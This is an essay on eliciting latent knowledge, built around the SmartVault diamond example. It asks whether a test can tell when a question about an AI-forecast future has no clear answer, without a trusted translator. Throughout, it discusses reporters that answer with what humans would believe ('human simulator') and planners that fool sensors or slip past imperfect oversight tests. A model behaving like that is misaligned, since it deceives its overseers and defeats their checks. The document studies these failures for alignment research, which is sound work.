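# Judging whether a question about an AI-predicted future has a clear answer, without a trusted translator

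## Why a question about an AI-predicted future may have no clear answer

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a machine-learning model to report what it represents about the world, including things that cameras and other sensors do not show. The problem is most pressing for AI systems that choose their actions by forecasting what would follow from each of many possible plans. People, or a model that imitates their judgements, choose among the forecasts, and they can choose well only if they can get true answers to their questions about a forecast. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and gave its standard example, a security system that guards a diamond. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on keeping powerful AI systems in line with human intentions.

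Some questions about a forecast may have no true answer. A capable AI planner can propose a future so unlike ordinary life that even a simple question, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault, no longer has a clear meaning. Someone who knew every fact about that future would still have to decide what the words should cover before answering. One response is to avoid such futures, but that depends on being able to recognise them. This seems to require a trusted translation from the AI's model of the world into human concepts, which nobody has. Researchers disagree about whether the translation is necessary.

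### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators (devices that move or switch things). The actuators can work together to protect the diamond from very sophisticated thieves. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to protect it, so an AI system operates them.

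That system is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. A planner searches through many sequences. People judge whether the outcome in the forecast footage looks good, another model learns to copy their judgments, and the system carries out a plan whose forecast scores well. Many of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow step by step, but the person only has to judge the predicted outcome.

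The weakness is that people judge the camera footage rather than what happens in the room. A plan that puts a convincing fake on the pedestal or feeds the camera a false picture scores as well as a plan that stops the thief. More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues support adding them, but they don't rely on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat any set of sensors. They also think it would be dangerous if people had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

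They propose to question the predictor instead. If a plan swaps the diamond for a fake, the camera keeps showing what looks like a diamond because of the fake. A predictor probably could not forecast the footage accurately for many plans of this kind without representing the swap somewhere in its internal state, but a person can't read that representation.

### Two reporters that agree wherever people can check

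The designers add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. They can train it on known cases, where people can answer with certainty and know that they can. For instance, they could let an AI run the vault that is so weak that everyone notices its attempts at tampering. They hope that a reporter that answers correctly in these cases will also answer correctly about plans that nobody can understand.

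Whether it does depends on what the reporter has learned to do. A person and the predictor may represent the world in terms of different sets of things and properties, called ontologies. A person's ontology contains diamonds, robbers and rooms, while the predictor's may contain anything that helps to forecast footage. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a predictor that has one variable for every point in space, recording what is there, whereas a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country". A reporter that they call a direct translator would find the diamond among the points, look up which of the person's categories its location falls under, and answer from that. Another kind, the human simulator, would ignore everything in the predictor's state except the forecast footage and the plan, and answer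 with what a person would conclude from those.

An appendix makes the difference exact in a toy world, the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between live and dead by fixed rules. The predictor assigns a probability P(h) to each possible complete history h of the grid. People in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects, such as a thing of size five that drifts diagonally. Suppose that someone asks how likely it is that such an object is at a certain place at a certain time. Let x(h) be 1 if the matching pattern of cells is there in history h and 0 if it is not. Let o(h) be the counts that people would see in that history, and q(o) the probability that a person who had seen counts o would give to the object's being there. Then:

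direct translator's answer = Σ P(h) · x(h), summed over all histories h

human simulator's answer = Σ P(h) · q(o(h)), summed over the same histories

In a known case, a person looking at the counts is certain of the answer and is right, so q(o(h)) equals x(h) in every history that matters and the two sums are the same. The sums differ only where people draw the wrong conclusion from the counts, and people cannot label those cases.

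Training therefore gives no reason to prefer the translator. If the labellers ever make a mistake, it favours the simulator, which copies the mistake. Adding harder cases with known answers rules out some simulators but not all. Christiano and colleagues consider a human operator who tampers with the camera on purpose and labels the result. Of a hundred software flaws that a person might think of, the operator uses number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong and loses out in training. A reporter that imitates an ideally thorough observer, who checks all hundred, gets it right but would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows. Designers also cannot simply favour the simpler reporter, since a translator may have to store a great deal about how each human concept shows up in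 a very large predictor. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, identified learning this mapping between the AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped that a year would bring either real progress towards a solution or a clear idea of why the problem is hard. No general solution has appeared by 2026, but Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have proved part of the difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They model training as a diagram of variables, decisions and rewards, and generalise the human simulator to an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe. They prove that if the evaluator never errs during training but would err somewhere outside it, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable systems may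 produce the simulator. The theorem covers only methods that look at behaviour alone, so it does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals. It also assumes, as Friedl and colleagues acknowledge, that the developers and the AI share one set of variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them, so questions without a clear answer cannot come up in that setting.

### Three reasons for having no answer

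A person who looks at a forecast and cannot say whether the diamond is in the vault may be stuck for quite different reasons, and it matters a good deal which reason applies.

The person may lack facts. The forecast shows a diamond on its pedestal, but the plan included some unexplained work on the camera. The person understands what a diamond and a vault are, and could settle the matter by spending a minute in the room examining the stone with a jeweller's loupe. Christiano and colleagues stress that the events leading up to a theft can be wholly beyond human understanding even when it is easy to understand that the diamond is gone. A good reporter is meant to supply such facts.

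The question's wording may also be ambiguous. Suppose the plan moves the diamond from its pedestal to a safe in the basement. The diamond is still in "the vault" if that means the building, but not if it means the room with the pedestal. The person who asked had one of these meanings in mind, and one follow-up question would reveal which. A reporter might not need to ask, because Christiano and colleagues assume a model that can predict how people would answer hypothetical questions about what they mean by their terms.

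The remaining possibility is that the concept itself does not settle the case. A commenter on the online post *implications of automated ontology identification*, which responds to ARC's request for feedback on the ELK report, points out that the words "the diamond" become ambiguous if a plan grinds the diamond to dust and leaves the dust inside the vault. The owner can know the position of every grain and can have said exactly which walls count as the vault. Diamond dust is still diamond, and is sold under that name, but the stone that the owner wanted to protect no longer exists. Another commenter on the same post mentions a diamond that has been taken apart into its molecules and put together again. Even if every atom is back in its old place, two people who agree on every physical fact could disagree about whether this is the same diamond or a new one made from the same material, and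 neither would have overlooked anything.

Some unclear cases will always remain, even if a reader is sure about one of these examples and says that dust is no longer a diamond, because cases shade into one another. Christiano and colleagues contrast a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, a central case of robbery, with a slow exchange of the diamond's atoms for new carbon atoms, one at a time, over many years. Exchanging one atom clearly leaves the owner with the same diamond, and no particular atom after that marks the moment of the theft.

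Only this failure of the concept counts here as indeterminacy. A question is determinate in a situation if someone who fully understood the situation could answer it without first deciding what the words should mean. If a camera has been compromised, the question is still determinate, even if the people watching the footage can't answer it. It is also determinate in the basement example, since the asker only has to say what they already meant. This distinction is not perfectly sharp. An owner who has never thought about grinding will, if pressed, give an answer about dust, and it may be hard to tell whether they are reporting what they already meant or making up a new meaning.

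Neither an unfamiliar ontology in the predictor nor human hesitation shows that a question has no clear answer. A predictor with a variable for each point in space has nothing that corresponds directly to a diamond, but whether the diamond is in the vault may still have a clear answer that is hard to extract. A predictor that used the owner's concepts could still forecast a future where the answer is unclear, such as one in which the diamond is a heap of dust. People also hesitate over doubtful footage of a situation that is clear, and feel no doubt over footage of a diamond that the plan has dismantled and rebuilt, because it looks like any other diamond. A human simulator would answer "yes" in that case too, even though it may be indeterminate whether this is the same diamond. Whether a future puzzles people is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it is indeterminate.

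### Narrow elicitation and the futures it leaves out

Christiano and colleagues deliberately set border cases aside. They call their goal narrow elicitation, which means the reporter must answer questions that already mean something to the person asking, where "the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening". It need not explain new concepts, and it may attribute an event to chance if the true cause is beyond human understanding. They judge proposed training methods by the same standard. To defeat a method, a critic has to describe a case in which the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and represents the facts that make the answer wrong. An odd answer about diamond dust would not count against the method.

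Part of the reason is practical, since researchers can agree on a blatant failure more easily than on a subtle one. But Christiano and colleagues also think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough to use powerful AI safely. They compare achieving a good future with guarding the diamond. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their later selves. If it is unclear whether people in a predicted future are alive or healthy, "something has already gone wrong", so a correct answer about that future is not needed.

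Christiano and colleagues sketch how a system might use such answers. A person compares forecasts of themselves a day ahead, rather than asking the AI how good a plan's distant consequences are. They might notice that they have eaten in one forecast and missed a meal in the other. They then choose the future self they would rather trust with the next decision. That self chooses a successor in the same way, with the AI predicting the choice, and the last self in a long chain judges what should happen to the world. Nobody in the chain has to answer a question beyond their understanding, but it must be clear at each link that the chosen successor is a living person in reasonable condition. Christiano and colleagues grant that small errors at each step could take the whole process off course.

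The planner may choose a future in which such questions have no clear answer, even if losing those answers means the future has gone wrong. Narrow elicitation requires the reporter to be right about the diamond only in determinate cases, so even a reporter that meets this requirement may answer "yes" when the vault holds a heap of dust. Its answer there depends on details that the known cases never tested. A reporter that looks for enough crystalline carbon inside the walls will say "yes", while one that looks for a single stone will say "no". The planner searches for plans that get a "yes", and a "yes" about dust scores exactly as high as a "yes" about an intact diamond. It might even be easier to get, since a thief has little use for dust. The more plans the search covers, the more likely it is to find one of these. Similarly, if tiny machines have gradually taken over the work of somebody's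 neurons, it may be unclear whether that person is still alive. If the reporter still answers "yes, everyone is alive", the planner will score that future as highly as one in which everyone clearly is.

The plan needs a way to refuse a future in which the question has no clear answer. The owner could ask more questions, such as whether anybody has ground up the diamond or taken it apart. Those have clear answers, and a narrow reporter would give them, but the owner has to think of the right question beforehand, and these are the futures people are least likely to think of. The owner could also forbid every plan too sophisticated to follow. That would keep out most of the strange futures, but the post on automated ontology identification argues that a system under such a ban would lose ground to rivals that took fewer precautions.

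The commenter who raised the rebuilt diamond makes a more attractive proposal, which is to let the reporter answer "ambiguous" in such cases and have the planner aim for futures in which the diamond is unambiguously safe. Nobody would then have to decide how to classify a rebuilt diamond. But the reporter would have to answer "ambiguous" in the right cases, and the commenter concedes that there may be no way to test whether a given case is ambiguous. The post defines an objective question as one with a "yes" or "no" answer in every case within some set, and its guarantees apply only to that set. It does not explain how to find out whether a newly forecast future belongs to the set.

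A determinacy test is a procedure that checks whether a given question has a clear answer in a forecast future, and passes or refuses the future accordingly. It can err by refusing harmless futures or by passing unclear ones, and the second error is much more dangerous with a planner that exploits every gap. Before deciding how many errors are tolerable, we need to know whether anyone can build such a test at all. To notice that "the diamond" no longer refers to anything in a forecast, the test would seem to need to know what in the predictor's state corresponds to the diamond, which is what a direct translator was meant to tell us.

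## The argument that the judgement is circular

The suspicion that a determinacy test needs the very translator it should replace can be set out as a short argument:

1. To know that a question is indeterminate in a future, one must know what happens in that future.
2. Only the predictor's internal state records what happens there, and it does so in the predictor's ontology.
3. Reading that record in human terms is translation.
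4. So anyone who can run a determinacy test already has the translator that they hoped the test would spare them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants a less demanding test has to reject one of them. All of them are close to the truth, which makes the argument persuasive, but each is overstated.

### Where the premises give way

A test can be useful without ever establishing that a question is indeterminate, because the planner may reject a future simply for lack of evidence. The test only has to ensure that the question has a clear answer in the futures it passes, which may take far less knowledge than a full account of what happens. A customs officer who finds the seal on a container intact can conclude that the container holds whatever the sender packed, without knowing what that was. Unless the goods can change by themselves, a question about them that had a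 clear answer when the doors closed still has one. The officer does need to know that the seal is the original, and a capable planner might forge its equivalent. The test therefore still needs some knowledge of the future.

People also have more to go on than the predictor's internal state. They know what the world is like today, and they have the plan and the forecast footage. If the plan only keeps the doors locked for a minute, the owner doesn't need access to the predictor to be confident that the diamond will not turn to dust. However, the strange futures come from plans that nobody can understand, and the footage is a poor guide to those futures. In these cases, the premise that people have only the predictor's internal state to go on is nearly right. It may even be too optimistic, because the internal state may not record the relevant facts directly. Christiano and colleagues imagine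 an AI that makes long-term predictions from alien principles about memes and sociology, without reference to what individual people believe or prefer. They think one could still translate those principles into predictions about individuals. But the predictor would have no record of each person that a test could look up, so someone would have to derive from the principles whether it is still clear who is alive.

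The argument depends mainly on the claim that reading the record is translation. The direct translator needs a function from the predictor's variables to each of the person's variables. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say precisely what these functions should do, or even why anyone should expect them to exist. Informally, each function combines two correspondences, one between the predictor's variables and reality and one between reality and the person's variables.

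Indeterminacy arises when reality is translated into the person's variables. Once the diamond is dust, no value of "the diamond's location" fits, however accurate the predictor's record is. Christiano and colleagues give another example, in which an AI knows that viruses cause flu while its human overseers blame miasma, or bad air. The overseers would want to hear that miasma was present if ten people fell ill after a party, and that it was absent if someone had poisoned the guests. The boundary between such cases is fuzzy because the human idea of miasma is inaccurate, and more knowledge about viruses would not sharpen it.

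A complete test therefore requires knowing what the predictor's state refers to and which cases the human concept covers. (The latter may depend on what people want the concept for, which is a separate objection.) An incomplete test may require neither, because it can use the predictor's state as evidence without interpreting it. A smoke alarm detects particles in the air but cannot tell burning toast from a burning sofa. Similarly, some statistical pattern in the predictor's state might correlate with futures in which a concept no longer clearly applies, even if nobody can say what the state represents.

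A test for whether a question has a clear answer is hard to check. Cases with known answers are clear by definition, so they include no examples of what the test has to catch. People can add unclear cases that they understand, for instance by grinding up a diamond and asking whether it is still there, but nobody can stage the futures that only a superhuman planner would think of.

### Which task yields which

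The circular argument treats several tasks as one. Let S be the set of situations that the planner might bring about, and fix one question, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" Let f be the function that gives the right response in each situation:

f(s) = yes, no, or none

where "none" means that the question has no clear answer in s. The notation is tidier than reality, since the border between "yes" and "none" is itself blurred, as the slow exchange of a diamond's atoms shows. It also goes beyond the formula for the direct translator in the Game of Life, which scores every history h as 1 or 0 and so has no room for a third value. With f in place of that score, the predictor's probabilities P(h) yield three numbers that add up to 1, and the probability that the question is unclear is the sum of P(h) over all histories in which f is none.

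Three tasks are worth distinguishing:

- Full translation means computing f(s) for every s.
- A full determinacy test computes, for every s, only whether f(s) is none.
- A conservative yes-test recognises the members of some set A, and f(s) is yes for everything in A. It may miss many other situations in which f is also yes.

Full translation yields both of the others. Anyone who can compute f can build the determinacy test by treating yes and no as the same, and the largest possible yes-test by approving exactly the situations where f is yes. The reverse does not hold for a single question. Swapping every yes and no in f would leave the determinacy test's verdicts unchanged, so we cannot tell from them which answer is right.

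This changes if the test accepts any question. The owner can then join the question about the diamond to one that has no clear answer whatever happens in the vault, such as whether fifty grains of sand make a heap: "Is the diamond in the vault, and do fifty grains make a heap?" If the diamond is elsewhere, the answer is clearly no. If the diamond is in the vault, the answer depends on what a heap is, so there is no clear answer. The owner can therefore learn whether the diamond is in the vault by running the test twice. The first run checks that the plain question has a clear answer, which it might not if the diamond had been ground to dust. If it passes, the owner tests the joined question, where a pass means that the diamond is gone and a refusal means that it is there. Two runs of a perfect, general determinacy test thus amount to a full translation, whatever the predictor's internal state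 looks like, so the argument that the judgement is circular is right about a test of that kind.

A determinacy test that is allowed to refuse clear questions can refuse every question joined to an unclear one, and so reveal nothing about the answers. But if it passes a joined question, it reveals an answer. Suppose the test never passes an unclear question, and it passes "Is the diamond missing from the vault, and do fifty grains make a heap?" Then the diamond cannot be missing, since the answer would depend on the heap. It cannot be dust either, since it would then be unclear whether it was missing. For this question, the test is a conservative yes-test.

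Conversely, a conservative yes-test is a partial determinacy test, since the question has a clear answer everywhere in A. If people also have a conservative no-test, which recognises a set B of situations where f is no, they know the question has a clear answer throughout A and B. If A contained every yes and B every no, the two tests together would be a full translation.

The owner of the vault could manage with only a yes-test, which approves a future only if the diamond is unambiguously safe, because the planner can refuse a burglary and a heap of dust alike. A determinacy test for the plain question isn't enough, because it passes a clean burglary as readily as a safe diamond. Combining it with a reporter that answers correctly wherever the question is clear gives a conservative yes-test, which approves a future if it passes the determinacy test and the reporter answers "yes". This fails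 if the reporter is a human simulator, because a theft hidden by a perfect fake passes the determinacy test and the simulator answers "yes". So a determinacy test screens out unclear futures but doesn't protect against a reporter that is wrong about clear ones.

A conservative yes-test is easy to build if it doesn't have to approve anything useful. If A is empty, the test refuses everything, so it never approves wrongly and takes no effort to run, but the SmartVault stands idle. A slightly better test approves only cases where the answer is already known to be yes, but this limits the planner to plans that people could have vetted themselves. Neither test contains a translator, so the circularity argument cannot show that every sound test needs one. It remains open how large A can be in a sound test that people can build, and how much effort that would take. The number of situations in A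 is a poor measure of its size, because the system carries out only one plan at a time. A test that approves a million ways of leaving the lights on is useless if thieves are at the door and it refuses every plan that would stop them.

### Cheaper in what sense

Compared with a translator, a test might need fewer labelled examples, a shorter description, less computation, or less trust in the component that reports. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

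A learner usually needs more examples to learn a more complicated rule. Christiano and colleagues consider keeping the reporter simple by training it to answer a single question. A translator for one question has to store only how a few human concepts appear in the predictor, while a human simulator still needs the whole human model of the world. If people could trust even one such narrow reporter, they could use it to train a general reporter, which would have to agree with it. But even a narrow translator can be very long. To count the people in a room, it has to identify people from the predictor's variables, and it must be longer if the predictor works with molecules, atoms or fields rather than solid bodies. Christiano and colleagues call this example unrealistic and note that the physical world has only finite complexity, but they expect that other mismatches between the predictor's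 model and the human one could have the same effect.

A full determinacy test never needs a much longer description than full translation, since one can always translate and then discard the difference between yes and no. It may need a far longer description than a narrow reporter, which can give any answer where the question is unclear. The test has to find where the unclear cases begin, and that border may be far more complicated than the difference between a diamond in the vault and a diamond in a thief's bag. If all the unclear futures shared some simple trait, the test would be shorter than the narrow reporter. The circularity argument doesn't establish which is shorter for a given concept and predictor.

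Christiano and colleagues point out that when a predictor has 10^13 variables, answering almost any question may mean looking at a great many of them, which takes a lot of computation even if the translator does little with each. But the translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already worked out, while a human simulator has to reach them again from the footage. A conservative test can also reduce computation by stopping early. If it has not established a clear answer when the time runs out, it refuses, so a shorter time limit leads to more false alarms but no false clearances.

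Checking a translation may also take less work than finding out everything the predictor represents. Christiano and colleagues compare people facing an unfamiliar predictor to people given the program that simulates their own universe. It might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules. People who already had the program might match its parts to everyday things in a few years, because the right match could be obvious once they found it. Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with that hope, and want a procedure that would let people recognise a correct match for any predictor. Even if that hope is right, a few years is too long to wait before each decision about a diamond.

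The circularity argument is about trust. People already know how to train reporters, but they lack a reason to believe a reporter's answers outside the known cases. A determinacy test would be worth having if people could rely on it for independent reasons, even if it were as long and slow as a translator. Making the test short and fast would not help if a learning process had produced it from the same human judgements that favour the human simulator.

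A rule's length still affects how far it can be trusted. Christiano and colleagues warn that when a human concept is a very complicated function of the predictor's internals, a reporter can easily invent the structure that people hope to find there. They also consider having people adopt a better model of the world that a learning algorithm has found. The new model might keep a variable's old label but change its meaning, which would be at least as bad as dropping the variable, and worse if nobody noticed. A short, fixed rule that anyone can inspect leaves less room for either failure.

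### A test that translates nothing

The Game of Life allows a test that is easy to run in all of these senses, and so simple that its mistakes are easy to see. The example is a made-up illustration, not a published experiment, and it builds on the appendix by Christiano and colleagues. In the game, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

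In the appendix, every object that people can name corresponds to one exact pattern of cells, which the direct translator has to store. The translator's description therefore grows in proportion to the number of cells in the object, while one of how people reason about objects grows more slowly. For large enough objects, the human simulator can be both shorter and faster than the direct translator. Since each word stands for one exact pattern, every question about an object has an answer. The illustration instead supposes that people learn their words from examples, as they do with "diamond", and have no exact pattern in mind.

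Suppose that people have seen only two scenes, each on an otherwise dead grid. One contains a square of four live cells. The other contains what players call a barge, six live cells in two short parallel diagonals. Neither pattern ever changes. The diagram shows these scenes beside two new ones, with # for live cells and a dot for dead cells.

```
square     barge      two squares     long barge

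##         .#..       ##.##           .#...
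##         #.#.       ##.##           #.#..
           .#.#                       .#.#.
           ..#.                       ..#.#
                                      ...#.
```

The test uses a window of 3 by 3 cells, each live or dead, so the window can show 2^9 = 512 patterns. Someone slides it over every position in the two familiar scenes and lists the patterns that appear. The square produces 17 patterns and the barge 20, counting the entirely dead window in both, and they share five, so the list has 32 entries. The test refuses a new scene if the window shows a pattern missing from the list at any position and any moment.

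No part of this procedure identifies an object. The list takes at most 512 bits, however large the objects are, and a scan needs one lookup for each position of the window. People can check the whole procedure by hand, and no learning process has shaped it to give answers they like. The list also works for many scenes besides the two used to build it. For example, a scene with a thousand squares passes as long as at least two dead rows or columns separate any two of them, because then no window touches more than one square.

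The two squares in the diagram have only one dead column between them. A window over the gap has live cells at its left and right edges and dead cells in the middle column. Neither familiar scene contains this combination, so the test rejects the question. This is a false alarm, because the question "Does the scene contain exactly two squares?" has a plain answer. The squares do not disturb each other, since every dead cell in the gap has two or four live neighbours, not three, and so stays dead.

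The long barge passes the test. It has one more cell on each diagonal than the barge, but its ends look like the barge's ends and its middle repeats the barge's middle, so every window shows a pattern already on the list. People who learned the word "barge" from the six-cell pattern can know the state of every cell and still have to decide whether the word means that one pattern or anything with the same build. The players' name for it, "long barge", does not settle this. If the question is "Does the scene contain a barge?", the test has therefore given a false clearance. The same list also passes a barge with ten thousand cells. For someone who defines a barge as having exactly six cells, the answer would be a clear no and the clearance would be correct. But the list is the same under either meaning, so the test cannot distinguish the two cases.

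Larger windows do not solve the problem. A 4 by 4 window can show 65,536 patterns, and a list made with it from the same two scenes rejects the long barge, because four live cells in a row now lie along the window's diagonal. But the list also rejects two squares with two dead columns between them. This is a false alarm, since the squares are just as plainly two, and the smaller window's list passed them. Once people add the long barge to the familiar scenes, the 4 by 4 list wrongly passes every longer barge.

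The list measures how familiar a scene looks in small pieces, whereas determinacy depends on the question as well as the scene. For the long barge, the answer to "Does the scene contain a square?" is clearly no, but "Does the scene contain a barge?" has no clear answer. A test that examines only the scene must give the same verdict on both questions, so it is wrong about one of them. Familiarity can indicate determinacy only if concepts happen to stop giving clear answers where unfamiliar patterns begin. That condition does not hold for the two squares, which look new although the concept gives a clear answer, or for the long barge, which looks familiar although the concept does not.

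An obvious repair is to keep a separate list for each question and ignore any pattern that has no bearing on it. Somebody then has to decide which patterns of cells matter to squares and which to barges. That already requires some translation, though much less than computing f everywhere. This is manageable on the grid because people can see what every cell is. A neural network may have millions of internal values, and almost every state combines some of them in a new way, so a designer who refused everything unfamiliar would refuse nearly every future. Methods that flag unusual internal states also have to ignore some differences, and to choose them well the designer needs some idea of which differences could affect the diamond.

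## Which mistakes a determinacy test may make, and how often

No determinacy test will judge every future correctly, so its designer has to decide which errors to tolerate. If the test rejects a future in which the diamond is plainly safe, the planner moves on to the next plan, and the owner can always reconsider the rejected one. If the test passes a future in which the diamond is a heap of dust, the system may carry out that plan and destroy the diamond permanently.

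### What each error costs

Philosophers who write about vagueness worry about both errors. "Where does the tail of a snake begin?" sounds like a question without an answer, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that anyone can find the tail by tracing down from the rib cage. It also reports that many physicists stopped asking whether heat is the absence of cold, or cold the absence of heat, after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as indeterminate. An earlier edition of the entry recommends balancing the risk of pursuing unanswerable questions against the risk of abandoning answerable ones. That is sensible advice for a scientist, who has no substitute for the abandoned question, but the second risk matters less to a planner, who usually has many plans and needs only one.

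A little algebra shows how far the balance tips. Let V be what the owner gains from a plan that leaves the diamond clearly safe, compared with refusing that plan. Let L be the loss if the future turns out to be unclear, and p the probability that the diamond is clearly safe. If these are the only two possibilities, the plan is worth carrying out on average only if

p · V > (1 − p) · L, which means p > L / (V + L)

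If the loss L is as large as the gain, a probability p just over one half is enough. If L is 999 times the gain, p has to exceed 99.9 percent. People can't estimate L well for an unclear future, because they can't say how bad it is if they can't say whether anyone in it is alive. This is a reason to demand a p close to 1. It is a reason to refuse everything only if the owner has something to fall back on, such as ordinary locks and a guard.

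The resulting standard is one-sided, like the conservative yes-test. The owner accepts a plan only if the answer is an unambiguous yes, and rejects it if the answer is "no", "unclear" or "unknown". The owner loses little by rejecting unclear futures if, as Christiano and colleagues hold, something has already gone wrong in them.

A one-sided test can refuse a plan without proving that the question is indeterminate, which would be hard to prove. The Stanford entry distinguishes cases that are borderline relative to some method of inquiry from absolute borderline cases, which no possible inquiry could settle. If people can't tell by looking whether a boy is obese, his mother can calculate his body mass index, which settles some doubtful cases, and then consult a weight-for-height chart, which settles others. He is an absolute borderline case only if every possible method fails. The difference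 between "unclear" and "unknown" matters only after the test refuses a plan, because more evidence may make the plan acceptable if the answer was merely unknown.

The owner also has to word the question so that "yes" is the answer they hope for. If they asked "Is the diamond missing?" and accepted every future without a clear yes, they would accept the heap of dust.

### Conservative and helpful

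Two formal terms from the discussion of ELK describe what a one-sided test should achieve. Let A again be the set of situations the test approves, f(s) the right response in situation s, and E the set of known cases.

- A is conservative if f(s) = yes for every s in A.
- A is helpful relative to E if A contains at least one s outside E.

Neither property is useful without the other. A test that refuses everything is conservative, but it leaves the SmartVault idle. A test that says yes to everything is helpful, provided that some situation lies outside E, and so is a test that answers by coin toss, if it tosses often enough. A test with both properties answers correctly in at least one case that people could not have labelled themselves.

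"Conservative" has a stricter meaning here than in its original setting, where the only wrong yes was a yes when the truth was no. Because f can now also be none, a conservative test must not return yes in those cases either, such as the heap of dust.

Helpfulness, by contrast, remains a weak requirement, since one extra case satisfies it even if the plan does nothing to stop a thief.

Conservativeness also allows no errors, so no real test is likely to have it. The union of two conservative sets is conservative, and a later argument that such tests require knowledge of what people value relies on this. Error rates, however, can add up. If two tests each wrongly accept 1 in 1,000 unclear futures, and the owner accepts whatever either accepts, the combined rate can reach 2 in 1,000.

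### Where the unclear cases begin

A one-sided test has to draw a line somewhere, but the phrase "clearly yes" is itself vague. Twilight lies between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when twilight begins. The word "borderline" seems to have borderline cases of its own, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

The obvious design for a determinacy test places a category called "unclear" between yes and no. The designer wanted to avoid a sharp line between yes and no, but this creates two sharp lines, one between yes and unclear and another between unclear and no. According to the Stanford entry, adding any finite number of further categories only delays the problem. If a thief slowly exchanges a diamond's atoms, it is as hard to say when the case becomes unclear as when the diamond is stolen.

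Some philosophers reject the idea of higher-order vagueness. Crispin Wright considers it an illusion, and Diana Raffman observes that speakers do not ordinarily discuss borderline borderline cases. Its defenders reply that people avoid repeating "borderline", as they avoid repeating "million", because the result is confusing, not because it is meaningless. *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings* (Bobzien 2013) argues that those who call higher-order vagueness incoherent or illusory have confused it with a different kind of borderline borderline case.

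Wright concludes that there are no definite borderline cases, and Raffman offers some evidence that calling a case borderline is always optional, since a minority of fluent speakers will draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. If they are right, two competent people can disagree about whether a case is unclear without either being mistaken, and a full determinacy test has no correct verdict to match. Their opponents answer that a pupil who uses "noonish" without recognising any borderline cases has not mastered the word. A one-sided test can work without settling this dispute because it relies only on agreement about definite cases, and even people who draw a sharp line between yellow and orange agree with everyone else that a lemon is yellow.

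To stay among the definite cases, the test needs a safety margin, and the philosopher Timothy Williamson offers a reason for one. He holds that vague words do have sharp thresholds, which nobody can locate. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a person can know that a human being is a child at n days old only if that human being is still a child at n + 1 days. Otherwise the person is right by luck. A designer can borrow the principle without believing in hidden thresholds. Let k be the number of atoms that a plan replaces in the diamond, and d a margin:

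accept k only if the answer is clearly yes for every number up to k + d

If the test miscounts the replaced atoms by no more than d, the diamond it accepts is still clearly the owner's. Nobody can find the point where the clear cases end, so the designer has to choose a fixed limit that everyone agrees is far from any doubt. The limit is sharp, but it isn't meant to define "the same diamond". A test can work despite higher-order vagueness if it only has to accept some of the clear cases, but not if it has to accept all of them.

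Some vagueness remains even with the margin, because "far from any doubt" is also a judgement. To be sure that they know the answer is yes at k, someone would have to know, by the same principle, that it is yes at k + d, so it must be yes at k + 2d. Each further layer of assurance adds another d to the margin, and at some point the designer has to stop adding layers.

A margin causes false alarms. Suppose the candidate plans replace between 0 and 10 percent of the diamond's atoms, spread evenly over that range, and the diamond is clearly the same one up to some point between 2 and 5 percent. A test with a limit of 1 percent accepts a tenth of the plans and refuses another 10 to 40 percent in which the diamond would clearly be the same one. If the planner has 10,000 such plans, 1,000 remain, which may be enough. But if every plan that keeps the thieves out replaces more than 1 percent of the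 atoms, none of those 1,000 will work.

A margin works only where cases vary along a scale, and some unclear cases don't. The Stanford entry discusses whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. Neither counting more carefully nor staying further from the edge would help, because there is no edge to measure from. The entry also discusses John Locke's prince and cobbler, who wake with each other's memories. People have never met a case in which one person's memories are in another's body, so either answer to "Which of them is the prince?" fits the way they have used the words. A diamond that a plan has taken apart and rebuilt raises a similar difficulty. The designer can only exclude a whole kind of change, for instance by refusing any plan that dismantles the diamond, and has to think of that kind of change beforehand. According to the entry, such cases tend to arise in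 unfamiliar situations, because people don't develop criteria for decisions they have never needed to make. A strong planner is likely to reach many such situations.

### What a search does to a small error rate

Suppose that the planner considers 1,000,000 plans, and that 1 percent of them lead to futures in which the question has no clear answer. The test wrongly clears 1 in 1,000 of those futures. The expected number that get through is

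1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) similarly estimates how many unsafe answers a language model will give in service by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate. It presents the formula as a first-order approximation that assumes independent queries under fixed conditions and does not model adaptive or adversarial behaviour. A planner's choice among plans depends on how the forecasts look, so the average number of errors is a poor guide to the risk.

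If the system picked at random from the plans that pass, the ten errors would hardly matter. Say that 100,000 of the cleared plans keep the diamond clearly safe, and that the test has removed all the clear thefts. A random choice then falls on an unclear future about once in 10,000 searches. But the planner takes the plan whose forecast looks best. Suppose that 1 in 10 of the unclear futures looks better than the best ordinary plan. There are 1,000 of these, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the test, so the probability that at least one does is

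1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 percent

Whenever that happens, the planner chooses an unclear future. With the same error rate, the test fails in one search out of 10,000 in the first calculation and in nearly two out of three in the second.

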